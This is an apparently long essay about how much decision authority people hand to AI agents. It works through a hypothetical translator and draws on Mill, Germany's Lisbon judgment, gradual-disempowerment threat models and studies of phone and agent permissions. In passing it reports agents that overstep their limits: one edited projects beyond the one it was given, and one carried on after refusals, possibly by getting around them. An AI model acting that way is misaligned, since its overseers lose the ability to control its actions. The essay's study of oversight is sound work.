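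Some professions require regular practice so that people don't lose the ability to do the work. Gan and Gan report that a nuclear reactor operator in the United States keeps an active licence only by working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Ana could do her own quoting and hiring for one week a quarter, which would show her how much of the work she can still do and introduce her to some of her clients.

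## The view that some decisions must stay with people whatever they agreed to

Suppose the company behind Ana's agent offers her a lower price if she makes all eight grants permanent. She has kept up her skills, understands the offer and wants to take it. On the strictest view of consent, her agreement still wouldn't bind her, because people can't sign away some kinds of authority.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

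The classic argument for this view concerns slavery. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may restrain a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. But he thought a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave should be void, writing that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Mill reasoned that society normally leaves a man's voluntary choices alone out of respect for his liberty, and that a man who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty in a single act.

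The standard objection is that this is paternalism, which the rest of the book condemns. If the man knows what slavery involves and wants the money for his family, a court that voids the contract overrules him for his own good. Nozick held that just steps lead to just results, and so thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

One reply is that refusing to enforce a contract interferes less than forbidding it. The man may serve his master for as long as he likes, and the court only declines to send him back when he stops. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin accepted in 1972 that Mill's position is paternalistic, but defended paternalism that preserves a person's ability to choose later. Joel Feinberg suggested in 1971 that the law may presume such a contract involuntary, because real consent to slavery would be rare and hard to verify. The reply about enforcement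 fits Ana's case best, because a court could strike out the word "permanent" and leave her eight grants in force until she withdrew them.

Mill's argument is harder to apply when people surrender their freedom in parts. Mill accepted that life continually requires people to consent to "this and the other limitation" of their freedom, and he distinguished this from giving it up. But enough limitations can have the same effect. Suppose a man has 112 waking hours a week and sells an employer the right to command one of them for life, then keeps selling more, one at a time. After 50 sales he still has more than half of his waking hours to himself, but after 112 he has none. If courts void only the sale that completes his slavery, he is still under the employer's command for all but one waking hour a week. To protect him properly, they would have to stop him from selling more hours than just the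 last one, and Mill's argument doesn't settle how many.

Courts could avoid choosing an amount by letting him cancel any of the sales. Mill leaned this way, and thought that people should perhaps keep some freedom to withdraw from every agreement except those about money. But a right to cancel only makes the decisions reversible, so it gives no reason to stop Ana at 64 decisions, or at 100, as long as she can really quit. Anyone who thinks some decisions must stay with her even then needs a different argument.

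### Germany's powers and the European Union

The European Union is the closest real case of a large transfer of authority made in parts, each with formal consent. Its member states gave it powers through a series of treaties:

| Treaty | What it added |
| --- | --- |
| Paris, 1951 | Joint control of coal and steel |
| Rome, 1957 | An economic community and an atomic energy community |
| Single European Act, 1986 | More decisions by majority vote, so that a country can lose |
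| Maastricht, 1992 | Monetary union, EU citizenship, powers in education and health |
| Amsterdam, 1997 | Asylum, immigration and visas |
| Nice, 2001 | Majority voting on further subjects |
| Lisbon, 2007 | Wider powers in criminal justice, trade and defence |

The gradual approach was partly deliberate. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recounts in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* that plans for a European federation failed in the early 1950s, when the French National Assembly refused to ratify a joint defence treaty. Governments then turned to economic integration, which was meant to make political union look like "the only logical next step".

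Germany had ratified every EU treaty before the Treaty of Lisbon, which its parliament approved in 2008. Fifty-three members of parliament, the left-wing party Die Linke and several citizens then challenged the treaty in court. They argued, among other things, that it left too little for the Bundestag, Germany's elected lower house, to decide.

The court started from the right to vote. If the Bundestag gave away all its important powers, Germans could still vote, but their votes would decide very little. The court therefore asked what the Bundestag would have left after all the transfers, and held that member states must keep "sufficient political latitude" over economic, cultural and social conditions.

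It listed five areas that matter most to a democracy's ability to govern itself:

- criminal law
- the use of force by the police and the army
- taxing, spending and borrowing
- social policy
- culturally important matters such as family law, schools and religion

The court left the EU some role in these areas. European countries may set up joint military commands, for example, but the Bundestag must approve each deployment of German troops.

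The court asked whether Germany kept substantial room to shape the central areas of life. It required no fixed number of powers to stay in Germany, and it called the share of German laws that EU law already influences irrelevant. By that standard, the figure of 64 decisions out of 100 is little help in judging whether Ana has given away too much. She could keep only ten decisions and still run her business if those ten let her shape its most important parts.

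The court allowed the treaty. Its summary, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), reports that the judges agreed unanimously on the result and by seven votes to one on the reasoning. But they found that an accompanying law gave parliament too small a part in later transfers, and Germany couldn't complete ratification until parliament had fixed that law.

The judges were strictest about the EU's power to acquire more power, and held that Germany may not let the EU decide how far its own authority extends. The treaty contained "bridging clauses", which let governments move a subject from unanimous to majority voting. Under the general bridging clause, the change would go ahead unless a national parliament objected within six months. Halberstam and Möllers (2009), in *The German Constitutional Court says “Ja zu Deutschland!”*, explain that the court didn't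 accept parliament's silence as approval. Germany's representative may agree to such a change only after parliament has voted for it, and under the general clause parliament must pass a new law.

This rule is easy to apply to AI agents. An agent that could approve its own new tools, or that added them unless Ana objected, would fail the court's test. Ana could adopt the rule without first working out how much authority is too much.

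The limits in the judgment bind Germany's representatives more than its people. Parliament can't give up sovereignty on the people's behalf, one treaty at a time, but the court said that Germany could join a European federal state if the people freely decided to, under a new constitution that openly gave up sovereignty. So the judgment doesn't quite require some powers to stay in Germany whatever Germans agree to.

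Ana is like the people, because she holds the authority over her own business. By the court's reasoning, she could hand over all of it, provided she made that decision openly. The seven managers who each let an AI agent approve their department's invoices are more like members of parliament. Each may delegate the approval of their own department's invoices, but the company's ability to check its accounts doesn't belong to any of them.

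### Whether the list of areas is arbitrary

Critics object that the court's list is arbitrary. Halberstam and Möllers dismiss it as "An Unnecessary Theory of Necessary State Functions". The court's main justification is that people have always considered these areas crucial, but traditions differ and can be selective. Control of the currency, for instance, seems as central to a state as control of its schools, yet it isn't on the list, and Germany had already given up the mark. The Czech Constitutional Court, which ruled on the same treaty in November 2009, declined to draw up its own list and left the question mainly to elected politicians.

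A list can be useful even if its exact boundaries are arbitrary, as a speed limit is. The objection is more serious if someone else imposes the list. Ana might reasonably decide to keep all decisions about clients and hiring. Another translator might enjoy bookkeeping and gladly hand over all contact with clients, and it's hard to see why a regulator should choose for either of them.

Halberstam and Möllers also found a safeguard that could backfire. Under the treaty, a country can pull an "emergency brake" to suspend a proposed EU law on criminal justice. The German court allowed Germany's representative to do this only on parliament's instructions, so if parliament is deadlocked, Germany can't pull the brake and the proposal goes ahead. Rules for AI agents could contain the same mistake. It makes sense to require approval before an agent gains authority, but requiring approval to pause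 the agent would protect the agent's authority instead of the principal's.

### When many people delegate at once

Mill allowed society to restrain people who harm others. Ana's grants of authority seem to affect mainly herself, but millions of similar grants might together change how much say anyone has.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a strong reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. If most of its revenue comes from companies run by AI, that reason weakens, and strikes no longer threaten it much. The companies may then use their money to influence the government, making it even less responsive to people. This can happen without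 any AI disobeying anyone. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, quote the paper's description of the result, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

The power to revoke a grant doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 100 firms can each delegate their work to AI. A firm that delegates gains 10 units of profit, but each delegation also costs every firm 0.2 units, because it leaves fewer trained people to hire and fewer customers with wages to spend.

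| Situation | Result for a firm that delegates | Result for a firm that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No firm delegates | – | 0 |
| 99 firms delegate | −9.8 | −19.8 |
| All 100 delegate | −10 | – |

All the firms would be better off if none delegated. But once they all have, a firm that takes its authority back alone sees its payoff fall from −10 to −19.8, so no firm has a reason to do so, even though each is free to. Kahn's railway passengers were in much the same position. A firm that never delegated does worst, even though it agreed to nothing.

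The example also weakens the objection about paternalism. A limit on delegation that covered all 100 firms would protect each from the choices of the other 99, as a fishing quota protects fishermen from one another. Justifying the limit would not require assuming that any firm had misjudged its own interests. Someone would still need the authority to impose it. Germany had a constitution and a court, but firms in twenty countries may have nothing comparable.

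One good objection to the argument is that if the agents really serve their owners, the owners could ask them for help. An agent could warn its firm about where things were heading, and a hundred such agents could negotiate a limit faster than people could. This would help if every firm wanted a limit, but a firm that expects to gain from being the last to sign could use its agent to hold out.

Widespread delegation also need not end in a permanent loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path from one to the other into four stages: people transfer important authority to AI, their real influence shrinks, they lose any realistic way to restore it, and the loss becomes permanent. This could happen even while people stayed alive and prosperous. But each stage needs its own evidence, and delegation alone doesn't show that the later ones will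 follow. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

I find this the most convincing objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but they don't measure how far it has gone. Still, lost skills and closed offices can remove the alternatives the objection relies on, so the third stage deserves the most attention.

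### Whether people had control to lose

Chin and colleagues report another objection, that people never had control and so can't lose it. Ana, for example, has never controlled the market for translation. They answer by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition control comes in degrees, and Ana has some because she decides what kind of business she wants and mostly gets it.

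Under this definition, Ana could control her agent perfectly and still not get what she wants. She could also lose control without any AI gaining it, because an unreliable agent might leave her business in a mess. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence, the level at which it would greatly surpass people, can already cause some loss of control.

In their account, reaching a goal requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Ana's grants cover all three parts. The agent filters the emails she uses to sense what is happening, decides which jobs to take and who does them, and intervenes by paying and writing to people. But control also exists at different levels, and a person can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Ana can stop choosing subcontractors and still be in control if she sets the agent's goals, can tell when it misses them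 and can then change something.

This test is a less arbitrary way to choose what should stay with people than a list of traditional subjects. Ana would keep the decisions about what her business is for, and she would still see enough of the results to know whether she is getting it. Letting AI filter her email is then more worrying than giving it the authority to hire, though it sounds much more innocent. People can still disagree about which goals are important. The test also doesn't help much with the 100 firms, each of which may fully control its own affairs while none controls the total.

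### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have begun to argue in public about how much people should hand over to AI. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that insiders hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged the audience to reject the consensus, and OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as his personal opinion.

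On November 25, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

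The same article quoted rivals who disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He opposed letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back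 on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

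The executives' stated positions on who should govern are close. Their companies also sell agents that take over more and more tasks, so their positions depend heavily on the distinction between governing and completing a task. That distinction is clear enough for a single car or a single drug. But quoting a price, accepting a job, hiring a subcontractor and paying a bill are all tasks, and an agent that does all four is running part of Ana's business. Much of government also consists of tasks, such as assessing tax returns, drafting rules and deciding who gets a permit. Officials could automate these one at a time without anyone proposing that AI should govern.

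Amodei acknowledged part of this problem, saying that meaningful human supervision should remain when AI helps build the next generation of AI, which might otherwise improve faster than people can control. His own company is an example of how hard it can be to tell where completing tasks ends and making decisions begins. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's codebase in September. That figure doesn't show who chose what to build, or whether the people in charge would have noticed a serious mistake.

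## Forgotten grants and automatic revocation, from phone apps to AI agents

Ana can agree to a growing total of authority only if she keeps track of it, and she is unlikely to take back a grant she has forgotten. Most of the views discussed so far therefore depend partly on how much people know about the permissions they have given. AI agents are too new to have a long record, but people have let phone apps use their location, contacts and messages for more than fifteen years, and researchers have tested how much of this they notice.

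### How phone apps gain permissions

Phone apps tend to ask for more permissions as they get older, a pattern known as permission creep. Taylor and Martinovic (2016), in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, took seven snapshots of Google's app store between October 2014 and June 2016, covering about 1.6 million apps. They counted only permissions that Android, Google's phone software, classed as dangerous because they guard personal data. Most apps were not updated in a given quarter. Among those that were, an average of 13.2% asked for at least one new permission, while 7.9% dropped at least one. At that rate, if each quarter were independent, an app updated every quarter would have about an even chance of asking for a new permission within 15 months.

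Calciati and Gorla also found that 49% of the 14,000 Android apps they studied asked for more permissions in later releases, according to *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025), a study of apps that plug into the video-call service Zoom.

The growth was slow, and much of it may have been careless. The most popular apps went from an average of 5.1 dangerous permissions to 5.5 over the 20 months. Apps added and dropped permission to change the user's calendar more often than any other, which Taylor and Martinovic think may reflect confusion among developers. For *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid interviewed 19 developers and found that they rarely removed permissions. Some asked for several because they weren't sure which one their app needed, so permissions can pile up without anyone intending it.

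Android didn't always ask users to approve the additions. At the time, it sorted permissions into groups, and once a user had accepted one permission in a group, the app automatically got any others it later requested from that group. An app that knew a user's approximate location could get the precise location without asking again. Ana's agent gains authority in much the same way when it gets a new tool under an old grant.

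### What people notice when they say yes

In 2011, an Android phone listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others in a laboratory as they chose and installed apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The proportion was similar in the laboratory, where four of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify looked at the list. Ten others knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed.

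Three of the ten who knew about the list said they had stopped reading it. About 90% of apps showed such a list, so a likely reason is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve things too often.

The survey also tested what people thought the permissions meant. Each person answered three questions, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Some mistakes were serious. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly said it allowed calls, and 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card.

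These users weren't necessarily reckless. In the survey, 71% had read reviews before installing their last app, and some people in the laboratory study had learned about permissions from reviews. Reviews are a sensible way to judge whether an app is any good, but someone who relies on them may still not know what the app can do. If she doesn't, she can't know what all her apps can do together.

Phones have since moved from one long list to separate requests that appear when an app first needs access. This should help, because the user is doing something that explains the request, but it doesn't solve the problem. Taylor and Martinovic cite a study by Eling and colleagues in which 40.4% of users still accepted intrusive and unnecessary requests made this way.

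### How often apps use old permissions out of sight

Even a careful answer to an app's first permission request may not cover how the app uses that permission later. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) lent modified phones to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded apps using permissions 27 million times, or more than 100,000 times per person per day. About 75% of these uses happened when the person had no sign that the app was running, and 60% happened while the screen was off.

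Most of this activity was harmless, such as checking whether the phone was online. But on an average day, apps also obtained sensitive data (a person's location, text messages or browsing history) about 5,100 times, and 77% of the time they did so out of sight. Android showed an icon when an app was using GPS, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests, mostly because apps could locate the phone in other ways.

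At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of the 423 uses, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing.

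The study shows that people can accept a permission and still object to many of the things an app does with it. Someone who lets a weather app use her location is probably thinking of the forecast on her screen, not of requests in the middle of the night. But the study doesn't show that people objected to a third of the 27 million uses. The researchers chose the screenshots to cover a wide range of apps and permissions, and it's easy to say "I would have blocked that" when nothing stops working as a result.

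A more recent survey suggests that people seldom review the permissions they have granted. In August 2022, Tahaei and colleagues asked 309 Android and iPhone users in the UK about their permissions, and 57.9% had never removed one. Some saw no reason to, some didn't know how, and others had never thought of it. Only the first group arguably chose to keep their permissions, and even they may have forgotten some of the permissions they had granted.

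### What people do when they see the record

Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, tested how people respond to reminders of how apps use their data. They followed 23 Android users for 22 days. For the first week, they only recorded what the apps did. They then gave participants AppOps, a settings screen for switching off individual permissions. In the last eight days, participants also received a daily message saying how many times apps had used their location, contacts, calendar or call records.

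| | AppOps alone, 7 days | AppOps and daily messages, 8 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reviewed permissions | 22 | 22 |
| People who switched any off | 15 | 16 |
| Permissions switched off | 272 | 122 |
| Permissions switched back on | 1 | 6 |

Interest in AppOps faded quickly. On the tenth day of the study, 39% of participants opened it, but within a week the daily figure was below 10%. The messages revived interest. Five people who had switched nothing off in the second week switched something off in the third, and 95 of the 122 later changes came in direct response to a message. One participant, whose phone had reported 4,182 uses, said, "It felt like I'm being followed by my own phone."

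Many of the 272 permissions that people switched off in the second week may have been ones they had never wanted, not ones they had forgotten, because Android had previously made them accept all of an app's permissions or do without the app. The 122 later changes are better evidence about awareness, because participants had already had a week to make them. The study had no comparison group that kept using AppOps without messages, but interest was fading before the messages began, so people probably would not have made most of the later changes without them.

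For Ana, this is good evidence that leaving a permission in place isn't the same as wanting it. These people had lived with their settings for months or years, and many changed them within days of seeing what the apps did. They also seemed content with the changes, since they restored only seven of 394 permissions, though the study was too short to detect later regrets.

Participants ignored a third of the messages, and only 17 of the 125 led someone to switch a permission off within ten minutes. People were also less likely to open their settings when they got a second message about the same kind of data, four days after the first. Almuhimedi and colleagues think this was probably because participants' preferences hadn't changed in so short a time. Some messages came at a bad time, such as one that covered a participant's running app during a run.

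### How Android takes back unused permissions

According to the Android Open Source Project, the average user installs more than 50 apps, and many of them go unused for long periods. With Android 11, released in 2020, Google began automatically removing permissions from such apps, so nobody has to remember to do it.

Suppose Ana installs a parking app for a trip in June, lets it use her location and then stops using it. After a few months without use, her phone resets the app's permissions, as if she had chosen "Deny" in the settings. Opening the app or tapping one of its notifications counts as use, but dismissing a notification doesn't. On Android 12 or later, the phone also stops the app from running in the background or sending notifications, and deletes its temporary files. Ana gets a notice listing the apps affected. If she opens the parking app the next summer, it will work again,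 but Android Developers' *App hibernation* explains that the phone won't restore the old permissions, so the app has to ask for her location again.

Google doesn't say exactly how long "a few months" is. In The Register's *Google extends right-to-be-forgotten to app permissions on older Android devices* (2021), a spokesperson confirmed that the vagueness was deliberate, to prevent people from using an exact figure to game the system. A personal blog post, billauer.co.il's *Android 12*, reports that the setting on one phone was 90 days.

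At first, the reset worked only on phones with Android 11 or later. In *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced that Google would extend it to phones running Android 6 to 10, starting that December and finishing in early 2022. The Register estimated that this would affect about two billion devices. But the reset is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later. For apps built for older versions, users have to turn it on themselves, which people who never look at their permissions are unlikely to do.

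Several kinds of app are exempt:

- apps that an employer manages in a separate work profile
- apps that a phone company installs to provide its service
- app stores that update other apps
- apps without an icon on the home screen or in the app menu

Developers can also ask users to exempt an app that is meant to work unattended, such as one that reports where family members are. This makes sense, since parents would want to keep receiving a child's location even if they hadn't opened the app for months. But such exemptions also cover some of the apps that most often use permissions in the background.

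Google's announcement and documentation explain how the reset works but don't report its results. They give no figures for how many permissions it has removed or how many people gave them back. The second figure would be especially useful. If people who reopened an app usually restored its permissions, the reset would mostly be a nuisance, and if they usually didn't, it would be clearing away permissions that they no longer wanted. (Some would restore them out of habit, so the figure would overstate how many people really wanted them.)

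The blogger who complained about the reset rarely needs a taxi, but when his car breaks down he needs one quickly and doesn't want to register with the taxi app again first. His case shows that a user can still want a permission he rarely uses, though one complaint can't show how common this is.

### Why disuse is a poor signal for an AI agent

An automatic reset would do almost nothing to reduce the total authority Ana has given her agent. The agent uses all eight grants every week, including the least active, which covers four decisions a week about renewing and cancelling subscriptions. None of the grants would come close to 90 days without use, so the agent would still make 64 of her 100 decisions.

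Android's version would be weaker still, because it tracks use of the app as a whole rather than each permission. If Ana opened the agent once to check a meeting, it would also keep its permission to pay bills and hire subcontractors. According to Android Developers, an app also counts as in use when another app calls on one of its services, as happens with password managers. An agent that other software called on every day would therefore never become eligible for a reset, even if Ana never opened it.

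Tracking each grant separately would fix that problem but not the main one, which is that an agent can do more damage with a grant it uses often. The two email grants account for 24 of the 64 decisions, so if every decision carries the same small chance of losing a client, they account for more than a third of the risk. A reset based on disuse would leave both in place and might remove a grant that Ana needs once a year, such as permission to send her tax documents to an accountant. It also wouldn't have helped Shane Mac, whose agent posted his bank balance to colleagues on its first monthly run, because a permission used every month doesn't look abandoned.

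Tracking disuse is still useful for finding permissions that are no longer needed. If Ana connects the agent to a client's shared folder and the project ends, the connection may stay open for years, and an attacker could misuse it, or an agent could do so by mistake. Removing it after 90 days without use would barely inconvenience her. This would reduce the agent's accumulated authority, but not the authority it uses to run her business.

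For grants the agent uses often, it would make more sense to track how long it has been since Ana last looked at them. If the agent had hired subcontractors every week for six months and she had never checked whom, the software could ask whether she still wanted it to. An expiring grant goes further, ending at a set time unless she renews it.

### How people decide what AI agents may do

Recent studies suggest that people find permissions for AI agents at least as hard to manage as those for phone apps. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imagined future assistant by deciding which personal data it could share in various situations, including some about health and money. Participants often gave the assistant too much access or too little.

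Wu and colleagues propose that software should learn people's preferences and make many of these decisions for them. Their model predicted participants' choices correctly 85.1% of the time, which is impressive given that it had only a few earlier answers from each person, but it still got about one choice in seven wrong. The proposal would also let a prediction count as a grant. Ana at least clicked "allow" eight times. If software had predicted her answers, her agent could have gained the same authority without asking her anything, and she would have even less idea of the total.

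The predictions would also be only as good as the choices they are based on. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve the same request repeatedly because they are tired or in a hurry, rather than because they have a settled preference. In its survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests all looked similar and "after that, I stopped caring". The phone users who gave up reading permission lists in 2011 had much the same experience.

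These people work with software for a living, and 73% of those surveyed said they fully understood what their agents do. The interviews suggest that this is too optimistic, because almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or said they had none. Several could judge the results they saw but not what had happened out of their view. The survey and the interviews asked about this differently, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks.

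Some interviewees had already found that a permission allowed more than they had in mind. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change a single project, and found that it had also changed others, which its permissions allowed. Another refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

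Asking people to set rules in advance may not help much. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a 2026 experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own rules beforehand. The people who wrote rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either other group. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was working, and people then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

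None of this research directly measures whether people know the total authority they have granted. *Let the Agent Do It?* relies on practitioners' reports, and Wu and colleagues used imagined situations. A direct test would ask people to write down everything their agent may do without asking, and compare their answers with its settings. Researchers could then show them the full list, including what the grants allow in combination, and count how many grants they withdrew. If people recalled most of their grants and withdrew few, Ana's silence about her eight grants would be fairly good evidence that she accepts the total. The phone studies give reason to expect that many people would forget many of their grants and withdraw more than a few.

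## Measuring how much decision authority has been handed over

To test whether Ana knows how much authority she has given her agent, we first have to measure it. So far we have counted decisions, and her agent makes 64 of her 100 each week. Other measures can give a different order when ranking the same people by how much authority they have handed over.

### Four measures of the same grants

The easiest measure is the number of active grants, which for Ana is eight. She could read this number off a settings page, but it depends on how the software company divides up its permissions. If the company had offered grants 6, 7 and 8 as one permission to "handle small jobs", Ana would have six grants and her agent would have the same authority.

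The share of decisions moved doesn't have this problem, because the eight grants cover 64 decisions however the company packages them. But it gives every decision the same weight. A third measure corrects for this by weighting each decision by its stakes and by how hard it is to reverse:

weight of a grant = decisions a week × cost of a bad decision × share of that cost Ana can't recover

With invented costs, Ana's grants come out like this:

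| Grant | Decisions a week | Cost of a bad one | Share she can't recover | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Meetings | 6 | $20 | 50% | $60 |
| 2. Choosing which emails she sees | 12 | $100 | 50% | $600 |
| 3. Answering routine email | 12 | $50 | 50% | $300 |
| 4. Paying small bills | 5 | $40 | 25% | $50 |
| 5. Subscriptions | 4 | $20 | 50% | $40 |
| 6. Quoting for small jobs | 8 | $200 | 25% | $400 |
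| 7. Accepting small jobs | 7 | $300 | 50% | $1,050 |
| 8. Choosing subcontractors | 10 | $250 | 80% | $2,000 |
| Total | 64 | | | $4,500 |

The $4,500 is what Ana would lose in a week if every decision went wrong. It isn't a forecast, and it is mainly useful for comparing grants of authority. Choosing subcontractors accounts for 16% of the agent's decisions but 44% of the weight, mostly because a bad translation may have reached the client before she hears of it.

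The fourth measure counts the effects that the agent can achieve only by combining grants. Someone lists outcomes that would matter to Ana and checks whether the agent has every grant each one requires:

- renewing a service and paying its bill (grants 4 and 5)
- turning a new client away without Ana knowing (grants 2 and 3)
- running a small job from quote to payment (grants 4, 6, 7 and 8)
- running a small job for a client she never hears of (grants 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8)

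Ana's agent can do all four. Ben, another translator who makes 100 work decisions a week, has made only two grants. His agent accepts about two contracts a week from large clients, and a bad one would cost him $3,000 that he couldn't recover. Once a week it also moves money between his bank and investment accounts, where a bad transfer would permanently cost him $1,000. The two grants don't combine into anything important, because Ben reads his own email and assigns all the work himself.

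| Measure | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live grants | 8 | 2 |
| Decisions moved, out of 100 | 64 | 3 |
| Weight | $4,500 | (2 × $3,000) + $1,000 = $7,000 |
| Combined effects | 4 | 0 |

Ana has given away more by three of the measures, but Ben has more to lose. Which grant Ana should take back first also depends on the measure. Withdrawing either grant 2 or grant 3 would cut the agent's decisions most, from 64 to 52. Withdrawing grant 8 would cut the weight most, from $4,500 to $2,500. Withdrawing grant 4 would barely change either figure, but it would remove three of the four combined effects. Even then, Ana would find out about a small job only when the bill arrived, because paying the subcontractor is the last step.

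The weights are guesses, and the list includes only the effects somebody thought of. Still, they show risks that the first two measures obscure.

### Formal and real authority

None of the four measures shows how much control Ana has over decisions that still come to her for approval. Suppose she changes grant 6 so that the agent drafts each quote and waits for her approval. The agent's share falls from 64 decisions to 56. But if she approves every quote without reading it, the agent still sets her prices.

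*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's directors, who may in turn depend on its top executives. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will usually not do so if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because her own choice might be worse.

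Their model makes this precise. Let B be the value to the principal of her best option, and E the chance that she learns enough to identify it. The subordinate learns enough to identify his own favourite with chance e, and she can expect that option to give her a fraction α of B. If she is informed, she chooses. If only he is informed, she approves what he proposes. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

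E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

For one of Ana's quotes, let B be $100, e be 0.9 and α be 0.8. If she is informed 60% of the time, she can expect $60 + (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $100) = $88.80, and the agent's choice prevails 36% of the time. If she is informed 10% of the time, she can expect $74.80, and the agent's choice prevails 81% of the time. If she never looks, she can expect $72, and the agent decides whenever it has a proposal. She has the same formal authority in all three cases, but if she approves everything, her right to say no has no effect on what happens.

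This can be a sensible choice. Being informed 60% of the time rather than 10% is worth $14 a quote to Ana, so if the extra checking takes more than $14 worth of her time per quote, she does better to skip it. Aghion and Tirole also describe a worse case, in which a principal has too many decisions to learn enough about each and approves many poor proposals. In their model, a subordinate also shows more initiative when his boss interferes less, but this benefit probably matters less with software.

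An AI can also gain real authority by choosing what to show people. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that managers may keep formal sign-off while a system that proposes options and frames trade-offs takes over much of the control. If Ana picks one of three subcontractors her agent suggests, she makes the final choice, but the agent has ruled out everyone else. Park adds that the company selling an AI system limits what the system will recommend, in ways customers can't change. Some of the real authority Ana gives up may therefore go to that company.

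Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the principal can stop him afterwards at some loss to herself. She will do so only when she expects to lose more by letting him continue, so smaller mistakes go uncorrected. Many programmers now supervise AI agents this way.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

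Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. Much of the data comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default it asks before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval for everything. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

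More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it later fell somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the very long turns are weak evidence about ordinary use.

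These comparisons don't follow a fixed group of people from their first session to their 750th. Those who trusted the agent least may have stopped using it early, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among those who remained. Some users may also have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the default.

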